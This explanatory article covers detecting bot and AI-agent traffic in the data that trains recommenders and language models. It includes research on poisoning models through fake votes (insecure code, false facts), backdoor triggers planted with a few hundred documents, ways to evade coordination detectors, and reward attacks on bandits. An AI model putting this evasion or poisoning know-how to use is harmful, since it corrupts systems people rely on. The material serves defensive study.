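The accounts that Anthropic links to DeepSeek had synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. To identify the companies, Anthropic also used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

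Moonshot's campaign was harder to detect because it used several types of account, which disguised the connection between them. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A training filter that dropped everything from such a network would also lose those customers' conversations.

This is a company's account of its competitors, and it includes no recall or false positive rate. The campaigns were collecting Claude's answers, not trying to change the model. The case does show that linking accounts can work on a language model's traffic, at least where customers pay, but a free video app has no payment details to compare.

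### When language models vary the behaviour

Clustering can find bots only if their accounts are more alike than chance would explain. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that groups of AI agents will weaken this signal, because each agent can adapt to its surroundings and imitate a person, and the group needs only occasional contact with a central controller. But agents may also start to act alike on their own. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

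In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how variation affects detection. They took real messages from up to 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers, and added fake channels run by a language model. Most tests had ten fake channels, each publishing ten ordinary posts a day as cover and one or four posts that pushed an invented story. They posted nothing on Telegram itself. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling fake channels from real ones (guessing scores 0.5).

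| What the detector compared | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect on copied posts | 0.36–0.53 when each channel reworded them |
| Shared links | Perfect with a common link | No use without one |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 when channels posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 on reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 without such names |
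| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one |

An operator can easily reword posts, stagger them and drop links, so the first three detectors offer little protection. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But quiet campaigns mostly went undetected. With one campaign post a day, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included at most one fake on average, despite the high AUC.

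This result does not fully carry over to SynchroTrap, because the timing detector in the Telegram test ignored what the channels were posting about, whereas SynchroTrap compares actions on the same target and can use a window of hours. Cover activity is a more direct threat. If accounts A and B in the earlier example each liked 12 more unrelated videos, their similarity would fall from 0.6 to 3 ÷ 29, or about 0.10, and the link between them would disappear. Likes also contain no text, so a recommender can't compare their meaning instead.

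But agents that share a model can still be detected. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis used one model to simulate 100 real channels, a classifier distinguished its posts from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.96. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, is now old, and newer models may be harder to recognise.

The similarity stops helping once everyone's posts come from the same model. The researchers also placed their campaigns among simulated channels, where ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar in meaning as real ones. The meaning detector's AUC fell to around 0.6, and it had to flag more than half of the 120 other channels to catch 80% of the fake ones. Some of the drop occurred because the fake channels also posted more cover material. Real users who write with the same AI assistant could cause a milder version of this problem.

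### Real people who act together

News makes people act at the same time. On June 13, 2025, the first day of the Iran–Israel war, the real Telegram channels published 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, ten times the daily median for that summer. Fast reactions are also normal on these channels, where about one in ten forwarded messages went out within roughly two minutes of the original.

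Detectors can mistake such channels for a campaign, and they flag some groups of real channels more often than others. For one quiet campaign, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the fake channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels, that means flagging about 30 real channels along with eight fake ones. The detector flagged 29% of the channels that collect and relay open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. In the first two weeks of the war, the detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates mean little, but a filter with errors like these would remove more of some communities' views from the training data than others'.

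A class assignment can look even more like an attack. Suppose 30 students rate the same five videos during a lesson, all from the school's IP address. If they have rated nothing else, every pair of students has a similarity of 1. If each then rates five different videos at home, each pair's similarity for the week falls to 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. An operator's accounts are more likely to keep acting together because new orders keep arriving. Waiting therefore helps tell the two apart, but the accounts of an operator who takes only one job will still look like the class.

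The minimum group size would keep this class from being flagged, but it would not protect a course with thousands of students. A shared address is also not strong evidence by itself, since Cao and colleagues found that a few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day.

An organised campaign by real people is harder to classify. Members of a fan club who agree to like a new song at noon are human and probably do like the song, but they are also coordinating to change what other people see. The developer has to decide whether the aim is to exclude automation or to stop any organised group from having too much influence, because a similarity score can't be used to determine whether a recommender should learn from these likes.

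Successful campaigns make bots even harder to identify, because the accounts they persuade start to behave like bots. In the fully simulated test, some stand-ins for real channels began repeating the invented stories after seeing them. These made up about one in six of the stand-ins that the detector wrongly flagged in the reworded campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account history and the direction of influence to separate persuaded accounts from bots, since a persuaded account changes its behaviour after seeing the campaign's posts. A learner can check that order of events only if it records what each account saw as well as what it did.

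## How accurate is a detector on a real stream?

A detector is usually less accurate on live traffic than in the laboratory, and its operator can't easily measure the difference. Researchers know which of their test sessions are automated because they started them. On a live website, a bot that the detector misses is recorded as a person. Even a correct recall figure doesn't show how much bot traffic remains in the training data.

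### From recall to contamination

Suppose a website receives 10,000 sessions, of which 20% are automated, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter removes 1,800 of the 2,000 automated sessions and misses 200. It also removes 80 of the 8,000 human sessions, which leaves 7,920. Automated traffic then makes up 200 of the remaining 8,120 sessions, or 2.5%.

But the learner trains on events. If each automated session produces ten times as many events as a human one, the 200 missed sessions count for as much as 2,000 human sessions, and the residual contamination is 2,000 ÷ 9,920, or 20%. In general,

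residual contamination = ke(1 − r) ÷ [ke(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)],

where e is the automated share of sessions, r is recall, f is the false positive rate, and k is the number of events in an automated session for each event in a human one. With e at 20% and f at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Recall | Contamination if k = 1 | Contamination if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 71% |
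| 61% | 9% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

A simple neural network that Choudhary and colleagues trained only on people and scripted bots caught 61% of AI agents. That figure is only a rough guide to how well commercial detectors work, partly because the researchers generated their bot examples from statistical distributions.

The k in the formula must be the value for the automated sessions that the detector misses. Behavioural classifiers do better when they see more of a session, so the missed sessions may be shorter than the average automated one. An operator who spreads many ratings over slow, ordinary-looking sessions would push k the other way.

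The false positive rate hardly affects contamination. Raising it from 1% to 10% in the first example increases contamination from 2.5% to 2.7%. A developer who monitors contamination alone could therefore discard a tenth of the human data without noticing.

Vendors often advertise accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, which depends heavily on the traffic mix. If 1% of sessions are automated, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. When Venugopalan and colleagues ran their honeysite test in 2023, DataDome advertised 99% accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.01%. On a stream that is 20% automated, those figures imply that it catches about 95% of the automated traffic. In the test, DataDome caught 55% of the traffic the researchers bought. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers chose sellers who promised undetectable traffic.

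DataDome's recall also varied widely between sellers. It caught 97% of requests from one seller and 20% from another of similar size. If 20% of a stream's requests were automated and the false positive rate were 1%, contamination after filtering would be 0.6% with the first seller's bots and 17% with the second's. A single recall figure is an average that depends on which bots were in the test.

### Confirmed bots are mostly the ones already caught

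To measure recall on live traffic, developers need to know which sessions were automated. They usually rely on a list of confirmed bots, most of which are listed because a detector caught them.

Suppose a filter catches 1,400 of 2,000 automated sessions, and complaints later expose another 30. The filter's true recall is 70%, but its recall measured against the 1,430 confirmed sessions is 98%, because the other 570 automated sessions are still recorded as human.

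These wrong labels can also make a better detector look worse. Suppose a new detector catches the same 1,400 sessions plus 300 of the hidden 570, and never flags a real person. Those 300 would count as false alarms among 8,570 supposedly human sessions, an apparent false positive rate of 3.5%. A developer might reject the new detector because it found bots that the old one missed. Training a detector on these records is just as risky, because they label the missed bots as human.

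Large datasets can have this problem too. Venugopalan and colleagues describe a study of 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites, the largest of its kind at the time. The study treated the decisions of F5, a bot-protection company, as correct, so it provided no information about the bots that F5 missed.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Human reviewers often agree with one another, but they may share this bias. A filter trained on their labels could then remove some opinions more often than others.

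### Detectors that learned how the data was collected

Research on Twitter bots shows that a detector can score almost perfectly without learning much about bots. Hays and colleagues trained simple decision trees, with at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, on widely used sets of Twitter accounts that other researchers had labelled as human or automated. They then compared the trees with the best published detectors.

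On one popular dataset, checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy, within two percentage points of a deep neural network. The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all posted about earthquakes.

The spam accounts in another dataset were collected over about eight months. Few were more than a month old when collection began, probably because Twitter kept removing older ones. An account's creation date therefore helped a simple decision tree reach 91% accuracy. In a third dataset, whose creators had automatically labelled every verified account as human, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy.

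These shortcuts stop working on accounts that somebody else collected. For each of ten datasets, Hays and colleagues trained a classifier on all the other datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.71 to 0.83 on accounts from the datasets they had trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.62 on seven of the ten omitted datasets. They scored 0.77 to 0.84 on the other three, but those datasets shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

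A developer can run the same check on a new bot detector. If one or two questions separate the classes almost perfectly, the developer should test those questions on data from another source.

### New people, new tasks and new tools

Some recent tests are stricter. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared people, scripted bots and AI agents on three shopping tasks. It trained classifiers on two tasks and tested them on the third. It also kept four of the twelve participants out of training, so the classifiers faced both unfamiliar people and an unfamiliar task.

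All four types of classifier labelled every human test visit correctly. The only mistakes were confusing bots with agents. One classifier labelled 46 of the 360 bot visits as agents, another labelled 47 of them as agents, a third labelled seven of the 216 agent visits as bots, and the fourth, a random forest, made no mistakes. Such mistakes wouldn't affect a training filter that excludes all automated traffic, but they would affect one that treats delegated agents differently.

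However, the test included only 24 human visits, from four people. Even if those visits were independent, 24 correct decisions would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 12% (at 95% confidence). Xu and Li call for a larger study. The same agent products appeared in training and testing, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a new agent.

New tools may affect detectors more than new tasks do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Leaving tasks out of the training data did little harm to the detectors' performance. Leaving out tools that the agents used reversed the detectors' ranking from the standard test, and the score thresholds chosen during training failed.

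A detector with a reasonable score can still produce mostly false alarms. In the same study, one detector caught 79.5% of attacks at a threshold that also flagged 28.4% of harmless cases. If 2% of cases are attacks, only about 5% of its alarms at that threshold are correct.

Changing the harness, which is the software around a model, can also defeat a classifier, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found. New tasks sometimes reduce accuracy too, and Wang and colleagues' classifier became much less accurate on them.

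Splitting one collection of traffic into training and test data usually hides these problems. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote their rules using 80% of the purchased requests and tested them on the rest, and the detection rate fell by less than half a percentage point. But all the requests came from the same 20 sellers. A better test would leave out one seller at a time.

### Accuracy changes after launch

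A detector can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the traffic changes. This is called drift. During their four-month study, Fayolle and colleagues noticed that several tools changed in behaviour or implementation. After two months, Venugopalan and colleagues were still receiving requests with new fingerprints and IP addresses from purchased bots. They suspect that a fixed set of machines was altering its fingerprints to look like more machines.

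Browser updates can also change TLS fingerprints. The fingerprints that Fayolle and colleagues recorded from Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 differed by one extension, probably because of an update to Firefox's encryption library. A filter that treats unfamiliar fingerprints as suspicious could start discarding real people's events on the day their browsers update.

A filter's overall recall also depends on the mix of bots. Suppose a filter catches 97% of scripted bots and 61% of AI agents. If agents make up 5% of automated sessions, its overall recall is about 95%. If they grow to half, recall falls to 79%, even though the filter still catches each kind at the same rate. With 20% of sessions automated, a false positive rate of 1% and k at 1, the same shift raises contamination from 1.2% to 5%.

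After this change, the share of sessions the filter flagged would fall from about 20% to 17%, which might mislead the developer into thinking there were fewer bots.

A direct test of drift would train a detector on one month's traffic and measure its recall on traffic from several months later. Wang et al., Choudhary et al., Fayolle et al., and Xu and Li don't report such a test, so we can't tell from their scores how often a developer needs to retrain a detector of AI agents.

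### Whose data the filter removes

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 160 of the 8,000 human sessions come from people who navigate by keyboard, and the filter wrongly removes 48 of those sessions and 32 of the other 7,840. The overall false positive rate is 80 ÷ 8,000, or 1%, but the rate for keyboard users is 30%. Their share of the human sessions falls from 2% to 1.4%.

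The effect on an individual can be worse. If a filter wrongly flags a person because of their browser or equipment, it will probably do so on every visit. A recommender would then never learn that person's tastes, even if the false positive rate for everyone else was close to zero.

Measured rates exist for a few privacy tools. The false alarms that the inconsistency rules from Venugopalan and colleagues raised on real users probably came from students who were using software that fakes the User-Agent header. The researchers also tried five common privacy tools on their own devices:

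- Tor, a browser that hides its user's location by relaying traffic, triggered a false alarm on every request. The location suggested by its IP address didn't match the browser's time zone.
- Brave, which alters some browser attributes, passed the rules that compare attributes within one request. It triggered some of the rules that look for changes over time, because it reported different hardware while keeping the same cookie.
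- Safari and the ad blockers uBlock Origin and AdBlock Plus triggered no false alarms.

A VPN can also make the IP address's time zone differ from the browser's, so VPN users might trigger the same rule as Tor users. The researchers didn't test VPNs separately.

Shared addresses affect far more people. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, explains that one address may now serve hundreds or thousands of people, partly because internet providers put many customers behind the same address. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report that these shared addresses are three times as likely to face rate limits as unshared ones, despite similar bot scores. Their share of a country's addresses is highest in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. A training filter that drops events from busy addresses would probably exclude more people in those regions, and one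 wrong decision could exclude a whole neighbourhood.

The agent studies by Wang, Choudhary, Fayolle, and Xu and Li and their colleagues give no separate false positive rates for people who use screen readers, dictation or password managers. There is good reason to expect detectors to mistake some of these people for agents. Dictation software and password managers can enter text without ordinary keystrokes, as several AI agents do, and a person who activates a button from the keyboard may leave no pointer path. The error rate will depend on the software and on the detector's other signals, so a developer has to measure it.

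### Estimating what the filter misses

Developers can measure recall by planting test agents in their own traffic. They run a variety of agents through ordinary accounts and don't give the filter the list of those accounts. After the filter classifies each session, they compare its results with the list and delete the planted events before training. Honeysites already work in much the same way. Venugopalan and colleagues gave each seller of bot traffic a different secret web address to keep the sellers' traffic separate.

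If the filter catches 430 of 500 planted sessions, its estimated recall is 86%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That figure applies only to the kinds of agents planted. Buying traffic from outside sellers adds bots that the developer wouldn't have thought of, and repeating the test every month shows whether recall drifts. Some agents should stay out of the filter's training data so that the test includes unfamiliar ones.

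Running the detector on a panel of verified people can measure its false positive rate, provided they use the product normally, on their own devices and with their usual software. The panel should include extra users of assistive technology, because a random sample may contain too few to measure the rate for them. If about 300 sessions from different people produce no false alarms, the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 such sessions, again with no false alarms.

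The developer has to verify that the members are human with a check that an AI agent can't pass. In two of the Twitter datasets that Hays and colleagues studied, accounts were labeled human because they had completed a CAPTCHA or answered a question in ordinary language. Neither test is good evidence now, so meeting people in person would be safer.

With both rates, a developer can also estimate how much of the stream is automated. If q is the share of sessions that the filter flags, then q = er + (1 − e)f, which rearranges to

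e = (q − f) ÷ (r − f).

Suppose the filter flags 18.8% of sessions, its false positive rate on the panel is 1%, and k is 1. If its recall on the planted agents is 90%, then 20% of sessions are automated and contamination is 2.5%. If its recall is 61%, about 30% of sessions are automated and contamination is 14%. The share of sessions flagged is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted agents match the bots actually in the stream.

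Delayed account reviews don't depend on that match. The developer takes a random sample of events that the filter accepted, waits a few weeks, and has reviewers examine the accounts behind them. By then, an account may have taken part in a coordinated campaign or made fraudulent payments. If reviewers find that 25 of 1,000 accepted events were automated, contamination is about 2.5%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Sampling events instead of sessions gives busy accounts the right weight, so the developer doesn't need to know k. This estimate is still likely to be too low, because reviewers will miss bots that keep behaving like ordinary users.

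## How much can deliberate fake feedback change a model?

In one set of experiments, 100 to 200 fake votes changed how a small language model answered questions on a chosen topic, even when ordinary feedback outnumbered them by a hundred to one. Changing a model's general behaviour takes a much larger share of its training data. The harm from automated events that detection misses therefore depends on how many there are and whether they all push the model in the same direction.

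### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. In some of the worst posts, Tay was only repeating what users had told it to repeat. Microsoft didn't say how much of the rest came from learning, so the episode is poor evidence of how quickly a model can be corrupted.

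Tay illustrates a limit of bot detection. Microsoft's account describes people acting together, and people can send a chatbot abusive messages without using bots. Even a perfect bot detector would have let those messages through. People can also cast fake votes by hand, although automating them takes less effort.

### What one user's votes can do

Tay's users could send it any text they liked. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers has less control, because the model writes the text they rate. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an ordinary user could still change with only prompts and votes. The attacker can only word questions so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, and then reward that answer. They can't edit answers, see the training data or modify the model directly.

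The researchers mixed such votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The main training method, KTO, uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to make the model more likely to give answers people liked and less likely to give answers they disliked. A training run took less than an hour on one high-end chip.

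The attacks had three kinds of target: an invented African animal called a "wag", false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a habit of writing Python code that doesn't check a website's security certificate. Skipping that check could let an outsider intercept the data. After training, the researchers asked the model about each target without the attacker's special wording.

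| Target | Poisoned answer chosen from two options | Poisoned answer to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | No effect with 200 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect with 200 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% of solutions |

The 65% comes from the stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker's prompts also contained the question the researchers later asked. The weaker version reached 51%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the weaker attack may only have removed the model's preference for the true answer.

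The false facts were much less effective on open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The model still gave its original answers after training on 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

The coding habit needed only the standard 200. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can shift a model between things it already does more easily than they can make it assert something new. Zephyr could already write both the secure and the insecure code, and the votes changed which one it preferred. The coding result is therefore the most relevant to a product like Cursor's, where users' reactions also favour some of the model's own code over the rest.

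The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability before releasing the update would have noticed nothing wrong.

The training method may matter a lot. The researchers repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reported an effect of 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on open ones. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but the two-option figure is far below 51% or 65%.

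Unlike a commercial pipeline, this experiment simulated votes by assembling a dataset, so no filter or account limit stopped poisoned votes from reaching the model. In the standard set, one vote in ten was poisoned, a share that a single user of a popular chatbot could hardly reach. Companies also combine ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and test a model before releasing it.

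Hillel and colleagues tried the special wording on GPT-5, and the model gave the false answer 43% of the time, so an attacker would have had false answers to vote for on a much stronger model. But the researchers couldn't train GPT-5, so they don't know whether the votes would have changed it.

### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Poisoned votes make up a small share of a real stream, but that may protect the model less than it seems to. For the false financial news, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback separately and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples.

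Their proposed explanation is that the poisoned votes all push the model the same way, while most ordinary votes concern something else and don't counteract them. Suppose a chatbot receives a million votes a month, and an attacker casts 200 of them about an animal that doesn't exist. Those are 0.02% of all votes but 100% of the votes about that animal. Another million votes on other subjects would halve the attacker's share of all votes but not change the share about the animal. On a popular subject, the attacker would have to compete with thousands of genuine votes. Similarly, 696 votes were enough to put Gemini 1.5 Pro first in the Chatbot Arena simulation because only votes on the leading models affected which one came first.

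*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this pattern on a much larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study, which concerned backdoors. These are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

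The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, as is normal. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed the trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough to create a reliable backdoor. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

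A trigger is an extreme case of a topic that nobody else votes on. No clean document contains the trigger, so no amount of clean text contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to live feedback, because the attacker in this study wrote every word of the poisoned documents, while a person who votes can only reward text that the model produces. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers about their targets directly into the training data, again as 200 examples out of 2,000, the model repeated them in 93% of its open answers. With votes, false facts had no effect on open answers at that scale. A product that trains on what its users type, as well as on how they rate answers, would give an attacker more of the control that Souly and colleagues assumed.

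An online learner also keeps training on other people's data after an attack. Souly and colleagues simulated this with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, since earlier research found it harder to plant insecure code or get around safety rules than to produce gibberish.

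Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to live feedback because they began with a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The poisoned examples taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the researchers found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. The attacker still wrote the answers in these tests. But in pretraining, fine-tuning and Hillel and colleagues' simulated votes, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so the pattern is probably real, though the exact number will differ between systems.

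### How a recommender can be kept from correcting itself

An attacker can also exploit the way a recommender's choices affect which genuine reactions it receives next. Researchers study this with a simple learner called a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, a bandit chooses one of several options, such as videos to show, and receives the reward for that option only. It has to balance choosing the option that looks best so far against trying the others in case one of them is better.

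A common type, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ√(ln t ÷ N),

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the bandit has tried the option, and σ describes how much rewards vary by chance. The second term is large for options with few trials, so the bandit goes back to them occasionally.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) considers an attacker who can alter each reward before the bandit receives it and wants the bandit to keep choosing a poor option. The attacker lowers the reward whenever the bandit tries a better option. After a few bad results, the bandit rarely tries the better options again, so the attacker rarely has to act.

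The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Controlling the bandit for a million rounds takes roughly twice as much total change as controlling it for a thousand. In one simulation with two options, a UCB bandit under attack chose the worse one in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, it chose that option 156 times. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack whose total change grows only with the square root of the logarithm, so going from a thousand rounds to a million raises it by only about 41%.

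Jun and colleagues point out that raising the poor option's own rewards would take much more manipulation, because the attacker would have to alter the reward every time the bandit chose it. A filter that looks only for suspiciously positive feedback could therefore miss an attack that promotes one item by lowering its rivals' rewards.

The attacker in these two papers is more powerful than someone running bots. A bot operator can add ratings but can't change those of real users, and a site that accepts one to five stars will reject anything outside that range. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to these realistic powers. Against a UCB bandit, the number of fake ratings needed still grew only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

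Suppose, for example, that a feed has shown videos A and B 100 times each, and viewers liked A 60 times and B 40 times. A script then adds 100 dislikes to A, which lowers its average to 30%, and the feed starts to favour B. Showing A to another 100 real viewers would add 60 likes and raise its average to 40%, level with B. But if the feed now shows A only once in every 100 recommendations, reaching those viewers takes 10,000 recommendations. By then the script's ratings, which were a third of the data when they arrived, make up only about 1% of it.

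### Fake ratings for ten films

Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of real people's ratings. They simulated viewers who liked each film about as often as real viewers had, and added fake ratings to promote the least popular film. Over a million rounds, the bandit recommended that film 99.68% of the time. An attack limited to ten fake ratings per film at a time, with pauses in between, did just as well, so a limit on sudden bursts of ratings wouldn't have stopped it.

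Adding the same number of fake ratings at random times had almost no effect; the bandit recommended the film in only 0.02% of rounds. The successful attacks used the bandit's running averages and counts to decide when to add ratings and how many. An outside operator would not normally see those numbers, so 99.68% is better read as a worst case than as what an ordinary bot operator could achieve.

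The simulation also leaves out much of what a commercial recommender does. The bandit had no filter and learned one average per film for all users. Real recommenders compare users with one another, so a fake profile's influence also depends on which real users it resembles. Zeng and colleagues list this as a gap in their model.

Their bandit received genuine ratings only for films it had recommended, whereas real people also find films through friends or search and rate those too. The researchers note that if such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ones at a steady rate as well, so the total amount of fake feedback could grow in proportion to time. Feedback on items that a recommender isn't currently promoting therefore makes the recommender harder to manipulate.

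### Broad drift and narrow changes

Research on image classifiers distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model makes any mistake, from targeted ones, which aim for a particular mistake. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that this division doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in generated text. For a training filter, it is more useful to classify attacks by how much of the model's behaviour they change. Broad drift affects most users or topics, as when a chatbot becomes more flattering to everyone, while a narrow change affects one product, fact or coding habit.

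Shifting a model's behavior broadly takes many fake events, because everyone else's events dilute them. In the earlier Cursor example, if the script that accepts everything supplied 1% of events instead of 5%, the threshold for showing a suggestion would fall only from 25% to about 24%. A filter can therefore miss some bots without allowing much broad drift. If 100,000 of a million events are automated, removing 91% of those leaves a dataset that is about 1% automated.

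A narrow change may depend on how many fake events get through, whatever their share. Suppose that 100 votes are enough, the smallest amount that had a clear effect on Hillel and colleagues' two-option questions. The filter's recall then has to rise with the number of votes the attacker sends:

| Fake votes sent on one topic | Recall at which 100 get through |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
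| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

To be safe, the filter would have to do better than the figure in each row. Yet 100 missed votes among a million genuine events are a contamination of only 0.01%, which would look excellent to a developer. The threshold of 100 is only an illustration. Planting false facts in open answers took thousands of votes, and a large commercial model could need many more or fewer.

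The table also shows that an attacker can make up for a better filter by sending more votes. If recall rises from 90% to 99%, the attacker needs ten times as many, which may be easy if software casts them. But 10,000 votes on an obscure topic are much easier to notice than 1,000, especially for a system that compares accounts with one another.

Average recall is also the wrong figure to use here, because an attacker's bots may be harder to catch than average. If they are like those of the seller whose requests DataDome caught only 20% of the time, 400 of 500 fake votes would stay in the training data.

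Fake votes that the filter misses can also accumulate. An attacker who gets ten past it each day has placed 200 in the training data after 20 days, although no single day looks unusual. How much of their effect remains by then depends on how quickly genuine feedback reduces it, and the clean-training test by Souly and colleagues suggests that this can be slow.

A person voting once a minute could also cast 100 votes by hand in under two hours, and even a perfect bot detector would flag none of them. Preventing narrow changes therefore requires measures that work whether a person or a bot cast the votes, such as limiting each account's influence on the model or testing each update on the topics an attacker might choose.

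## How should a learner treat AI agents that act for a person?

A learner should keep data that reflects the person's decisions and use data that reflects the agent's own decisions cautiously. When an agent acts for a person, some of its traffic reflects what that person wants, and the rest reflects the tendencies of the language model. A server receives both in the same form, and the current ways for agents to identify themselves don't show which is which.

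### One errand in the log

Suppose Maria tells an agent to buy fair-trade coffee for less than £12. The shop's log might contain these events:

| Event | Who most likely decided it |
|---|---|
| Search for fair-trade coffee under £12 | Maria |
| Visits to the first six product pages | The agent |
| Purchase of brand B | The agent, within Maria's limits |
| Five-star rating when the shop asks for one | The agent |
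| Repeat order a month later, after Maria asks for brand B by name | Maria |

A recommender that treats clicks as interest would infer that Maria likes six brands, most of which she has never heard of. The two purchases look identical in the log, but only the second is good evidence of which brand she prefers.

Such errands are becoming more common. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% (roughly eightyfold) in a year from a very small base, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security in Fortune (2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which covers the same report, says that agents still produced only a tiny percentage of all traffic in 2025. But more than 95% of AI-driven traffic (including crawlers) involved retail, streaming and media, or travel, where companies often rely on recommenders.

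### What agents choose when the choice is theirs

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how each affected AI agents' choices. The agents favoured products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose ones the shop endorsed. Like people, they preferred lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied greatly between models.

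People also click more on whatever comes first, and developers of recommenders often correct for this bias. A correction estimated from people's clicks may not work for agents, and a correction estimated from one model's clicks may not work for another model.

Language models also tend to favour text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias*, a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Laurito and colleagues had models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human raters did. Comparing them with humans helps test whether the AI-written descriptions were simply better, but the panel of raters was small. If a shop's ranking learned from such choices, sellers would have a reason to let AI rewrite their listings, whether or not human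 customers liked the result.

The choice of model can also change how often an account gives feedback at all. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated a social media feed for 50 user profiles. An agent read a profile and then browsed for 400 rounds, with ten posts in each, liking as many as it wanted. The researchers repeated this with six models, which liked very different shares of the ordinary posts:

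| Model | Ordinary posts liked |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% |
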